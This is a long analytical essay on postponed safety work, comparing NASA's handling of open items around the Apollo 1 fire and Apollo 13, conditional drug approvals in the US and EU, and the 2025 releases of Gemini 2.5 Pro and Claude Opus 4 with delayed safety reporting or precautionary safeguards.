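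Communications were poor all afternoon. The crew could not turn off one of the microphones, and ground stations had trouble communicating with each other and with the spacecraft. People at three locations tried to find the fault, sometimes without coordinating. By 6:20 p.m. the countdown had reached ten minutes before the simulated launch, and the team held it there while they tried to fix the problem.

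The times in Apollo Explorer's chronology show how quickly the fire developed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:30:55 p.m. | Power fails momentarily |
| 6:31:04 p.m. | A crew member reports fire |
| 6:31:19 p.m. | The cabin ruptures |
| 6:31:23 p.m. | Voice contact with the crew ends |
| About 6:36 p.m. | Workers open the hatches |

The crew had about 15 seconds between the first report and the rupture. Getting out unaided took at least 60 seconds in good conditions, and they could not open the inner hatch if the cabin pressure was more than about a quarter of a pound per square inch above the pressure outside. The oxygen had already raised it to about 2 pounds per square inch above the outside pressure before the fire started. The heat then raised the cabin pressure to at least 29 pounds per square inch, roughly twice normal air pressure, and the vent could not release it fast enough. Technicians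 had given the hatch extra leverage in October, but not enough to open it against that pressure.

The rupture relieved the pressure, but it also drew flames across the couches, and the cabin filled with smoke and carbon monoxide. The medical panel estimated that the astronauts lost consciousness 15 to 30 seconds after the first suit failed, and that there was no chance of reviving them after about four minutes. They died of asphyxia from toxic gases, with burns as a contributing cause.

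Workers on the pad had trained only for normal hatch removal, and their gas masks were meant for handling rocket propellant. Better preparation would have improved their chances of reaching the crew quickly. But the panel that reviewed emergency provisions doubted that any amount of preparation would have prevented injury, given the speed of the fire and the design of the hatch.

### What the board did and did not establish

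The review board never conclusively identified what started the fire. It thought the most likely cause was an electrical arc near the floor at the left front of the cabin. Wires powering the environmental control system's instruments ran through this area, between the environmental control unit and the oxygen panel. Investigators found three arcs that could have caused the disaster, two of which showed signs of poor engineering and installation.

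The board found defects in the design, installation and rework of the spacecraft's wiring, and it criticised the environmental control unit for being hard to remove and repair. The unit had been removed repeatedly, but the board did not show that anyone had damaged the suspect wires at this location while taking it out.

The panel that brought together the technical evidence found nothing to link the source of ignition with open work, known faults or failed qualification tests. Unfinished work could still have affected how the fire spread, which is why the configuration panel drew attention to the foam.

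The board was much more definite about the conditions of the test, which it called "extremely hazardous". The cabin contained pure oxygen at high pressure and a large amount of combustible material near possible ignition sources, and the crew had no quick way out. The approved plan included both the oxygen and the hatch. Technicians could have completed all 80 open changes, and the test conductor could have signed an accurate constraints list, without altering either.

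The configuration panel acknowledged that it had only compared the spacecraft with the approved design and listed the differences, without assuming that the design itself was adequate. NASA's checks before the test were similarly limited. They could show how far the spacecraft was from being finished, but nobody was given the job, as part of these checks, of deciding whether it would be safe to shut a crew inside the finished spacecraft.

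## Apollo after the fire: tighter control of changes, and the one missed on Apollo 13

After the fire, engineers rewired the Apollo spacecraft and gave it a new hatch, and NASA ordered North American to identify and control every potentially combustible material on board. NASA also changed how it handled unfinished work. Crews could still fly with known faults, but only after engineers had worked out what each fault could do and a manager had accepted it. This worked well for reported faults, but it missed a 1965 change that a supplier had left half finished, which led to an oxygen tank fire on Apollo 13 in April 1970.

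### George Low's change board

Houston already had a change board before the fire. From June 1967 its Configuration Control Board met almost weekly under George Low, who had become spacecraft program manager in April. In *What Made Apollo a Success?*, Low started from the premise that every change is undesirable, because it voids all earlier test and flight experience and may have effects that engineers do not foresee.

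The board's members included the heads of Houston's technical directorates and the contractors' program managers, who together covered hardware, flight operations, the crews, safety, medicine and science. They advised Low, who made the final decision on every change. Lower panels handled minor hardware changes early in development, crew procedures and computer programs. The board handled larger hardware changes and every hardware change after delivery. Spacecraft 012 had acquired 623 such changes after it was delivered. By 1970, according to NASA's account of its management systems, NASA's resident panel at the factory could make an exception during final checkout or launch preparation. It could approve a change needed to make a single module work, but had to report it within 24 hours.

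By July 1969 the board had met 90 times and considered 1,697 changes, approving 1,341 and rejecting 356. Low attributed the high approval rate to earlier screening, saying that only changes others thought mandatory for flight safety reached the board. If so, the board rejected about one in five of the changes that others had thought mandatory. These figures cannot be compared with the 623 for spacecraft 012, which counted smaller changes. The board examined a small piece of plastic for the inside of an astronaut's ballpoint pen in as much technical detail as the new hatch.

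Late changes continued. In August 1968, two months before the first crewed flight, the program director, Samuel Phillips, began a weekly review of all changes that added work at Kennedy. According to Apollo Explorer's chronology, he considered their volume a major concern and insisted that the boards approve only mandatory ones.

Low applied the same discipline to paperwork, which had still been changing on the morning of the fatal test in 1967. He wanted the crew's flight books finished about six weeks before launch (Low, 1969). After that, a board would consider only changes that were mandatory for flight safety, each with a written justification.

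### Closed problems and explained problems

NASA also rebuilt its system for reporting faults. *Apollo Experience Report* (Adams, 1974) describes how poorly the old one worked. New problems peaked at 1,800 a month in late 1966. Contractors recorded them on computer tapes that were never up to date, and some reports got lost because nobody collected them in one place. Contractors did not have to tell NASA about dented tanks or contamination, since these did not count as failures.

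NASA widened the definition and had each main contractor set up a central office for problems. In late 1967 the contractors stopped using the tapes for current information and began faxing each report to Houston. Staff there kept a list of open problems, at first by hand. Low's board reviewed the problems that stayed open longest, which gave managers a reason to deal with them.

The program had a rule that no flight could leave with "unresolved or unexplained problems". It sounds absolute, but there were two ways to satisfy it:

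- **Closed:** NASA agreed with the contractor's analysis of the cause and with the action taken to stop the problem happening again.
- **Explained:** NASA agreed to leave the problem uncorrected. The contractor had to show that the mission could proceed without harm if the problem recurred, and an authority such as Low's board had to decide that no correction was needed.

An explanation had to state how a recurrence would affect the mission, whether anyone could detect it in flight and what the crew should do. If the explanation relied on backup equipment, the contractor also had to check that it did not undermine another explanation, because two faults might each be harmless as long as the other system worked but dangerous if they occurred together.

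The rule was an improvement on 1966, when staff at Kennedy could close records before the retest. Adams thought it was stricter than necessary. He suggested that future programs should not have to resolve every problem before flight, and could set priorities by how critical the equipment was.

### Open items at the readiness reviews

Before NASA accepted the Apollo 7 spacecraft, the first to carry a crew, it took over the agenda of the acceptance and flight readiness reviews. Until then, the contractor had reported on its own work and chosen most of the issues for discussion. According to Brendle and York (1974), in another *Apollo Experience Report*, teams led by NASA engineers now spent about three days going through the data on each system. They recorded each problem on a form, with a recommended action and the event before which it had to be done, such as a test, shipment or launch.

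The teams also had to check that every open change was linked to the right event, because most of the open changes in the fatal test had lacked that link. They also compared the serial numbers on the installed parts with the records, so they no longer relied entirely on what the contractor had written down.

Approval was still conditional. Engineers signed a statement that their system was ready "with the exceptions of" the documented open items. Before a flight, the contractor had to show the review board its open work, waivers, any significant unresolved failures, and the parts whose failure alone could be critical.

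In 1972, NASA postponed a check on a spacecraft but kept a record of what still had to be done. During the acceptance review of the spacecraft, which later flew to the Skylab space station, an engineer noticed that nobody had recorded the position of the retaining nuts on five valves in the environmental control system. The contractor, by then called North American Rockwell, said that it had checked them but did not have the paperwork available. The chairman told it to check again during a later round of work. The contractor opened a record that named the person to contact and required each nut to be level with the valve housing or sunk into it. A NASA reviewer agreed to close the form but added that any valve that failed had to be rejected. The item was minor, but NASA handled it better than the unsuitable cabin materials of August 1966, which the contractor only had to list before shipment.

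### What crews flew with

The Apollo 7 spacecraft left the factory in much better condition than spacecraft 012. Reviewers found 13 deficiencies at its final acceptance review in May 1968 but nothing that might prevent a launch, according to *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history. North American cleared up all 13 before shipment. The spacecraft's design certification still came with open items, which NASA's centers had to close before the flight readiness review. On 3 October NASA declared the crew, the vehicle and the supporting teams ready.

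NASA did knowingly accept a serious hazard on the rocket used for Apollo 8, the first crewed flight of the Saturn V. In October 1968, a review board considered a catastrophic engine failure in the first stage, which would produce loads far greater than the spacecraft could withstand. According to Apollo Explorer's chronology, the board judged such a failure a remote possibility and accepted it as a flight risk.

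The board knew about this danger and accepted it only because it judged the probability to be low. The Saturn V had flown only twice. On the second flight, Apollo 6, defects that had not appeared on the first caused major failures in the rocket's propulsion system and in the adapter that held the spacecraft. Engineers made changes and ran extensive ground tests before Apollo 8, which gave the board more evidence than the two flights alone. Its estimate could still have been wrong, and the crew would then have had little protection.

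NASA's argument was much stronger for a fault that appeared on Apollo 10. In lunar orbit, the temperature in one of the fuel cells, which generated the spacecraft's electricity, began to swing and set off an alarm. The swings did no damage, but Low pointed out that until engineers understood them, nobody could be sure they would stay small. NASA and two contractors analysed the system's stability, then ran a complete fuel cell to check the result. They found that a small disturbance could start the swings when the power load was high and the temperature low, and that the swings would always remain limited. They gave the next crew a procedure for stopping them. In Adams's terms this looks like an explained problem, since the swings could still occur.

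The first five crewed flights produced 116 such anomalies, and according to Low, NASA settled every one before the next launch. It usually had about six weeks to do so, and for the last month the spacecraft was full of propellant, which made changes and retests difficult.

Waivers also continued. During acceptance tests, the tank that later flew on Apollo 13 as oxygen tank 2 released 0.81 pounds of oxygen an hour in a test of its minimum flow, about 13 per cent more than the specification allowed. The contractor and NASA's local office approved a waiver for that tank and three others. The excess flow played no part in the accident as the investigators reconstructed it, and the dangerous defect had no waiver because nobody knew about it.

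### A change left half finished

Beech Aircraft built the tank for North American. It held very cold oxygen for the fuel cells and for the crew to breathe, and an electric heater kept the pressure up. Two thermostatic switches were supposed to cut the heater's current if the temperature reached about 80°F.

The original specification covered only the spacecraft's 28-volt power. At Kennedy, however, technicians used a 65-volt ground supply to pressurise the tanks faster, and North American added this supply to the specification in 1965. The heater switches now had to work at 65 volts on the ground as well as 28 in flight, but the ones Beech ordered for the new tanks were still rated for 30 volts.

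The Apollo 13 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations, and Recommendations* explains why the mistake stayed hidden. The switches could carry current at 65 volts while closed, and a cold, fairly full tank kept them closed. If they began to open at that voltage, an electric arc would weld them shut. In flight they would need to open only if the tank was nearly empty. Beech had tested them in an oven, where they opened and closed without the heater's current running through them.

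NASA's history of the tank lists many occasions on which someone might have noticed:

| Date | Event | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| February 1965 | North American revises the tank specification | A 65-volt ground supply is now required |
| July 1965 | Beech issues a new specification for the switches | The rating stays the same |
| March 1966 | Critical design review, with NASA, North American and Beech | The design becomes the baseline |
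| November 1966 | Inspection of the first finished tanks against the drawings | The baseline is confirmed |
| November 1968 and May 1969 | Acceptance reviews of the Apollo 13 spacecraft | The tanks are accepted |
| January 1970 | Flight readiness review | The oxygen system is recommended as ready |

In November 1966, inspectors confirmed a design baseline that already included the wrong switches. NASA had skipped this checkpoint for spacecraft 012. After the 1967 fire, NASA also examined the high-pressure oxygen system specifically for fire hazards and missed the danger again.

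The review board called the mismatch a serious oversight shared by NASA, North American and Beech. It arose before Low's reforms, when management controls were less detailed, but it went undetected for the nearly three years that the reforms were in force before the flight.

### How emptying the tank damaged it

In 1968 workers tried to lift the shelf holding the tank out of another spacecraft while one of the shelf's bolts was still in place. The lifting fixture broke and the shelf dropped about two inches. North American analysed the loads, repeated its normal tests, which did not involve filling the tank with liquid oxygen, and closed the record. The review board thought the tank probably had a loose fill tube, which the drop or some other handling had moved out of place.

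The tank next held liquid oxygen in March 1970, during a countdown rehearsal at Kennedy, and technicians then could not empty it in the normal way. They first suspected a filter in the ground equipment. On 27 and 28 March they emptied the tank with a new method. They ran its heater continuously for about eight hours, and later also repeatedly pressurised the tank with warm gas and vented it.

As the tank emptied and warmed, the switches began to open for the first time with 65 volts across them. They welded shut, so the heater kept running. Parts of the heater assembly probably reached about 1,000°F, which severely damaged the Teflon insulation on nearby fan wires. The temperature reading went off the top of its scale, and meters on the heater's control panel would have shown that the current never cut out, but nobody realised what this meant.

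The technicians had not broken any rules. Houston's test criteria allowed 65 to 85 volts with no time limit, and the team had put the new procedure through the change control system. Everyone involved assumed the switches would protect the tank.

Managers then had to decide whether to replace the shelf. Replacing it at Kennedy risked damaging other equipment, because the special tool for the job was at the factory. They drew up a list of questions, mostly about the fill tube, and got them all answered, but their information was poor. The senior managers did not know about the eight hours of heating. The Houston program manager and Kennedy's director of launch operations did not know about the dropped shelf either. The managers also believed, probably wrongly, that a tank in a test spacecraft had been just as hard to empty. They concluded that the tank was fit to fly.

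The Apollo 13 Review Board stated that NASA would have replaced the tank if it had known about the long heating with failed switches. NASA's management review, part of the same inquiry, was more cautious, calling any claim about what managers would have decided with correct data "highly speculative". Both could be right. Managers would surely have replaced the tank if they had known that the switches had failed, but if they had known only about the eight hours of heating, they might have assumed, like everyone else, that the switches had worked.

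Nearly 56 hours into the flight, the crew switched on the tank's fans. A short circuit set fire to the damaged insulation, the tank failed, and the escaping oxygen blew a panel off the service module and caused a leak in the other oxygen tank. The crew could not turn back at once and had to use the lunar module as a lifeboat. The investigators could not examine the tank, so they described parts of this account as only probable. But ground tests showed that the switches would weld shut at 65 volts, that the heater would then get hot enough to ruin the insulation, and that an arc could ignite it.

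### Whether Apollo's success vindicates conditional approval

Spacecraft 012 had a lot of open work that was visible but badly tracked. Apollo 13's tank also had an open item, because nobody had finished or verified the voltage change, but for five years it was on no list and the work looked finished. Low's board could decide only on changes that someone proposed, and nobody proposed new switches. Looking back over the board's 90 meetings, Low found few decisions, if any, that he would have made differently. He may well have been right, but he was judging only the decisions that had reached him.

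NASA's treatment of finished items made such a gap harder to spot. Its management review explained that engineers regarded flight equipment as either flightworthy or not, and seldom searched the old records of anything that had passed. The record on the dropped shelf was closed, so the flight readiness board did not discuss it. The Apollo 13 Review Board recommended that when a critical system gave trouble shortly before launch, managers should see every earlier problem with that equipment, including those already corrected, and that an expert on the system should take part in the decision. The old records would have shown managers the drop, but the switches would have come up only if someone knew the tank well enough to question them.

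Apollo's flight record is too short to show that conditional approval was safe. Apollo landed crews on the Moon with open items and waivers, and it lost nobody in flight on eleven crewed missions. But if every flight had carried a one-in-ten chance of killing the crew, there would still have been nearly a one-in-three chance of eleven safe returns. The review board also called one of the eleven, Apollo 13, "nearly catastrophic".

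Testing also contributed to Apollo's success, and Low gave it most of the credit for the spacecraft's reliability. Components that were otherwise ready to install failed 5 per cent of the vibration tests and about 10 per cent of the temperature tests. He thought that if those failures had happened in flight, NASA would very likely still have been waiting for its first crewed landing.

Apollo offers some support for a narrower claim, that flying with a fault can be reasonable once engineers understand it. The fuel-cell swings are the best example, because engineers knew the cause, had shown the effect was limited and had given the crew a remedy. The Saturn V engine is a weaker example, because the board knew the result could be disastrous and relied on it being unlikely. In both cases, someone had at least examined the danger before accepting it.

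Postponing a listed item that nobody has properly examined, such as the cabin materials in spacecraft 012, is different from postponing one that has been examined. Managers could not even accept or postpone the fault in Apollo 13's tank switches, because they had never heard of it. It would not have come up in any review of open items, but a single test of a switch opening at 65 volts would have revealed it.

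## Medicines approved before their confirming trials are finished

Drug regulators have a much longer record of postponed work than Apollo does. They have approved hundreds of medicines on condition that the maker finishes testing them afterwards, and researchers have counted how often makers did so. These conditions apply after release, since a drug that fails the test can lose its approval.

### How the two systems work

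The American version, accelerated approval, dates from 1992 and grew out of the AIDS crisis. To win ordinary approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a company usually has to show that its drug helps patients live longer, feel better or function better, which can take years. Accelerated approval lets the company begin with a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement that stands in for the benefit. For a cancer drug this is often the share of patients whose tumours shrink. The FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) sets out the process:

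1. The company shows that the drug affects the surrogate in patients with a serious or life-threatening disease.
2. The FDA decides whether the effect is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", taking into account how severe and rare the disease is and what other treatments exist.
3. If the FDA approves the drug, the company can sell it but must also run a confirmatory trial to check the benefit itself.
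4. If the trial succeeds, the FDA grants full approval. If it fails, or the company doesn't pursue it diligently, the FDA can withdraw the drug.

The European Union has granted conditional marketing authorisations since 2006. *A Statistical Concept for Conditional Marketing Authorisation* lists four requirements. The drug's benefits must outweigh its risks on the evidence so far, it must address an unmet medical need, and the company must be likely to supply full data later. The benefit of having the drug now must also outweigh the risk of not yet having those data.

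The authorisation lists "specific obligations", the studies that the company still has to complete, with published deadlines. It is valid for one year. According to PPRI's *Conditional marketing authorisation*, to renew it, a company must apply at least six months before it expires and submit an interim report. The European Commission (2006) also required the package leaflet to tell patients that the authorisation is conditional.

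American approval continues until someone ends it, while a European authorisation must be renewed every year, which gives regulators a regular chance to end it. For example, the EU authorised belantamab mafodotin, a drug for multiple myeloma, in August 2020, and the authorisation ended in December 2023 after a recommendation not to renew it.

### How often companies meet the condition

Two recent counts cover almost the whole history of the American system. Ronnebaum's *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals (AAs)* (2026) left out vaccines and gene and cell therapies. *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, by the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research, included vaccines. Both counted a drug more than once if the FDA had approved it for several diseases. For Europe, *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)*, by Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and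 colleagues (2026), followed a smaller group of drugs, all for cancer, until March 2025.

| Count | Approvals | Confirmed or converted | Still conditional | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronnebaum, US, 1992–2025 | 291 | 60% | 26% | 14% |
| Friends of Cancer Research, US, 1992–2024 | 344 | 55% | 32% | 13% |
| Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues, EU cancer drugs, 2017–2022 | 26 | 38% | 54% | 8% |

In both American counts, about four in five of the decided approvals were confirmed and one in five were withdrawn. Most of the undecided approvals are recent. Of the 110 that Friends of Cancer Research found, the FDA had granted 87 within the previous five years.

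The real success rate is probably lower than four in five. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025) found that drugs with larger benefits finished their confirmatory studies sooner, so failures may be more common among the drugs still undecided. Full approval does not guarantee much benefit either, since a quarter of the cancer drugs in the same study showed low clinical benefit when they converted to full approval. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) describes Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy that missed the main goal of its confirmatory trial and still received full approval for children who could walk.

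Ronnebaum's conference poster gives reasons for 37 of the withdrawals. In 54 per cent of these, the trial failed to confirm a benefit. In 27 per cent, about ten cases, the company had sold the drug although nobody had run a trial to confirm its benefit.

Late trials are more common than abandoned ones. In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2022), the US health department's inspector general reviewed 278 accelerated approvals granted up to the end of 2021 and found that 104 still had incomplete trials. Of those, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were between five and nearly twelve years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs, had spent more than $18 billion in four years on the drugs with overdue trials. Eglovitch (2023), in *Study: Half of confirmatory studies for accelerated approvals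 are late*, reported on a study of drugs approved between 2012 and mid-2021, which found that companies missed the due date for more than half of the confirmatory trials and faced few consequences.

Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty* (2026), found 24 overdue requirements in January 2026. Half were less than about five months late, but seven were more than a year late and one was almost five years late. The total of 24 doesn't show whether punctuality has improved since 2022, because the inspector general's count of 35 that year was of drug applications, not individual requirements. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of the 67 US cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation in 2025 had passed their deadline.

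In Europe, 4 of the 14 cancer drugs still on conditional authorisations in March 2025 had passed the last deadline listed for them, one by three years. But these deadlines can change. *Postauthorization Changes to Specific Obligations of Conditionally Authorized Medicines* (2019) found that 27 of 69 obligations had changed after authorisation. Some changes may have been sensible, but a company no longer looks late once its deadline is extended.

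The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* for 2024 classes a study requirement as "closed" if the company has fulfilled it or the FDA has released the company from it, for instance because the study is no longer feasible. The staff at Kennedy would have recognised this weakness in the records. The report covers every kind of study that companies owe after approval. The FDA never received 101 of the 750 annual status reports due that year.

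### Makena, 2011 to 2023

In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection meant to reduce the risk of premature birth in women who had already had one. The company had shown an effect on an intermediate result and had to run a trial to confirm that the drug helped, but the trial did not confirm it. In 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the approval, and the company asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022. The FDA (2023) withdrew its approval of Makena and eight generic versions on 6 April 2023.

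Women had been able to receive the drug for about twelve years, and for the last two and a half, the FDA's drug centre had wanted it off the market. When the FDA announced the final decision, it acknowledged that suppliers had already distributed some stock, and told patients with questions to consult their healthcare provider.

Makena's withdrawal was unusually slow because the company fought the decision. Companies have contested only three proposed withdrawals, and in 92 per cent of the cases with known details they gave up the approval voluntarily. Doctors may respond before the regulator does. Craven (2025) reported in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* that use of several cancer drugs fell after their confirmatory trials failed.

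Even when a company cooperates, a slow trial can leave patients exposed to an unconfirmed drug for years. The FDA approved Zepzelca for a type of lung cancer in June 2020. According to Attobrah (2026), in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*, its maker announced six years later, on 12 June 2026, that a trial of 724 people had failed. Patients on Zepzelca alone survived for a median of 8.7 months, compared with 10.7 on standard chemotherapy, although those on Zepzelca had fewer severe side effects. The FDA withdrew the approval for that use on 30 September, less than four months after the announcement.

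### The reform of 2022

In December 2022, Congress tried to shorten both delays. The new law lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and set enrolment targets and milestones for the trial. Companies must report progress about every 180 days instead of once a year. If a company neglects the trial, the FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw the drug.

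Starting the trial early matters because approval makes it harder to run. Once patients can get a drug from their doctor, they have less reason to join a study that might give them a placebo. According to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Says Confirmatory Trials Should Start Before Accelerated Approval*, cancer drugs converted to full approval nearly two years sooner if the confirmatory trial was already running when they received accelerated approval. Some of that difference may come from the companies, since a well-funded company with a promising drug is more likely to start early.

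In its draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA said it would generally consider a trial under way if it met three tests:

- The trial has a realistic completion date.
- The company's progress and plans give enough assurance that it will finish on time.
- The company has begun enrolling patients.

If recruitment is likely to be especially hard after approval, the FDA may require the company to finish enrolling patients before approval. The company can sell the drug before the trial has a result, but it must first show that it has started the work and can finish it. The reform therefore moved part of the condition from after release to before it.

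Companies seem to have responded. Citeline's *FDORA Effect?* found that 10 of the 11 new drugs with accelerated approval in 2023 had confirmatory studies under way or complete. The exception was a vaccine for a tropical disease. The FDA can also make exceptions for rare diseases. In September 2025 it approved Forzinity for Barth syndrome, which affects fewer than 150 people in the United States, although the company had planned to pay for its confirmatory trials by selling a voucher that came with the approval. The company had until early 2026 to begin enrolment.

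Contested withdrawals may have become faster too. Under the new procedure, the FDA took seven months to withdraw the myeloma drug Pepaxto. Under the old one, it took 11 months to withdraw Avastin's approval for breast cancer and 30 months to withdraw Makena. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, and the FDA had already begun withdrawing more cancer drugs in 2021, before the reform.

The faster procedure also helps only if the FDA decides to use it. Ocaliva, a liver drug approved in 2016, failed its confirmatory trial in 2024, and some patients suffered serious liver injuries. The FDA refused full approval but left the drug on sale while it considered more data, including a comparison with untreated patients that favoured the drug. It did not ask the company to withdraw Ocaliva until 2025, after finding further safety problems.

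### Limits of the comparison with AI

Accelerated approval mainly postpones proof that a drug works. An AI company that postpones safety work usually knows that its model is useful but is less sure what harm the model could do. A closer parallel is a safety study that the FDA orders after approving a drug.

In 2021 the FDA approved Tavneos for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, although some of its experts objected, partly because the company had supplied limited safety data. The FDA required the company to run another safety study. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reported that the company had enrolled only 21 of the planned 300 patients by autumn 2025. Meanwhile, the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused. Liver damage was one of the side effects the study was supposed to investigate.

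The people at risk also differ. Patients with a fatal disease and few other treatments may reasonably accept an uncertain drug because waiting could kill them, whereas most AI customers can keep using an older model while a company finishes its safety work. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each. The patients who took the risk also stood to gain from it, unlike the bystanders an AI model can harm.

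Medicine also has clearer outcomes to measure, such as how many patients in each group of a trial are alive. An AI company can count how often its safeguards block harmful test requests, but that rate is a surrogate for the harm it wants to prevent. Attacks that would show whether the surrogate is reliable may be rare or go unnoticed.

Drug regulators have struggled with weak surrogates even when they had biological evidence to guide them. Key FDA staff thought a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy would need to raise a missing protein to at least 10 per cent of its normal level. In 2016 the FDA approved Exondys 51 after trials in which levels stayed below 1 per cent. Its maker did not produce confirmatory data by the deadline and was still selling the drug in 2026.

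Finally, a regulator can stop a drug company from selling a drug. An AI company that sets its own conditions may also decide whether it has met them and whether to withdraw the model if it hasn't. Companies withdrew most failed drugs voluntarily, but they knew the FDA could revoke approval if they refused.

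## Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4: two kinds of unfinished safety work in 2025

In 2025, Google and Anthropic each released a model with a different kind of safety work unfinished. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published the first safety document for it 22 days later. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May with stricter safeguards, before it was sure the model needed them.

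If a company postpones a test, nobody knows what the test would have found. If it postpones only the report, it knows the results but everyone else has to take its word for them. Sometimes a company has run its tests but they don't settle whether the model is dangerous, so it postpones proof. Postponing protection is usually worst, because people can then use the model before anyone has dealt with a danger the company already suspects. The flammable materials in spacecraft 012, for example, were on a list but still in the cabin.

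### Google's late report

In *Gemini 2.5*, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, Kavukcuoglu (2025), introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental" and said it led common benchmarks by meaningful margins. Google made the model available to all Gemini users by the end of March, according to its post *The latest AI news we announced in March*. Google did not publish a model card, the document in which it normally reports how it built and tested a model.

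TIME later reconstructed much of what followed, and Nolan and Kahn (2025) recorded Google's first response in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days after release |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases the experimental model | 0 |
| 2 April | A spokesperson says that a safety report is "forthcoming" | 8 |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card | 22 |
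| 28 April | Google adds results from tests for dangerous capabilities | 34 |
| 9 May | Google updates the card to cover a newer version of the model | 45 |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer report | About 94 |

Critics said that Google had broken promises made on three occasions. In July 2023, it agreed at the White House to publish reports, including safety results, on major public releases that were more powerful than any before them. That October, it accepted a G7 code of conduct with a similar clause. In May 2024, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, which also required companies to explain how governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing their models. In August 2025, 60 UK lawmakers made the same accusation in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported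 that the letter objected to the first model card's lack of detail as well as to the delay.

Google denied breaking its commitments and said it had tested the model before release. Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that the company used experimental releases to collect feedback from limited use, and would publish a model card when the model went into production. It is hard to call the use limited, because Google had by then offered the model to hundreds of millions of free users, according to TIME.

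It is less clear whether Google broke the exact terms of its promises, because the passages that Nolan and Kahn quoted set no deadline for a report. The lawmakers may have noticed this, since they asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, and to publish its reports on a fixed timetable. The case against Google is stronger on the promise to explain the role of outsiders, because the April update mentioned external testers without naming them. Google named some of them to TIME in August, five months after the model's release.

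Like Google, OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, released in February. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had still not published a safety report for it by late August.

### Whether the tests were late too

When the first card appeared without results, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, suggested that Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have finished them and decided to hold back the results until a fuller release (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

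Google probably did a good deal of testing before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the company ran a range of evaluations "prior to release", and an internal council reviewed the results of some of them and made the release decisions. The card gave figures for ordinary safety tests, such as how often the model broke content rules compared with an older one. It also listed tests for severe dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, but didn't give their results.

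The May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives the results without dates. Google wrote there that its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any "critical capability level", the point at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm without added safeguards. Google can reason this way because it sets an alert threshold well below each critical level. If a model stays under the threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level.

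This method would allow Google to release a model before finishing the severe-risk tests on it. It is unclear whether that happened here. The May version of the card leaves out the phrase "prior to release", but this may mean nothing, since Google had reworded much of the text and extended it to a second version of the model.

The timing matters because Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, though it did not reach any critical level. Google thought a revision within months might reach the critical level, so it planned more frequent tests and sped up its work on safeguards. The public could not have learned this before 28 April. Either Google knew on release day and reported it more than a month late, or it tested late and found out after it had opened the model to hundreds of millions of people.

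At least one outside test was late. Google defended itself by citing checks by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, but it told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after release.

The longer card also disclosed that Google had no dedicated evaluation of whether the model could greatly accelerate AI research. Google answered "likely no" because the model did poorly on a related benchmark. That answer may well have been right, but nobody outside Google could judge the reasoning until Google published it.

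Google later revised even some of the figures it had published in the first card. It first reported that the original model's violations of Google's content rules were 3.6 percentage points lower than the older model's for text, and 4.2 points lower when the input was an image. In May it reported 7.0 and 0.8 points for the same comparisons. Google said that it had improved its tests and that the old and new results were not directly comparable. Improving the tests was reasonable, but within a month the image result changed from the larger of the two improvements to much the smaller one.

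Sandra Wachter, an Oxford researcher, told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety later. The comparison fits a company that postpones its tests. Testing a plane but publishing the results late is less dangerous, though passengers can't tell which of the two a company has done.

### Claude Opus 4 and the unanswered question

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models, groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The company had released all its earlier models under level 2, or ASL-2, which includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests and defending its weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 requires stronger defences, suitable against sophisticated attackers without government backing.

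Anthropic wrote in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 could help enough with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to need the ASL-3 standard. It applied the standard anyway and said it would keep evaluating the model. It might remove or relax the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

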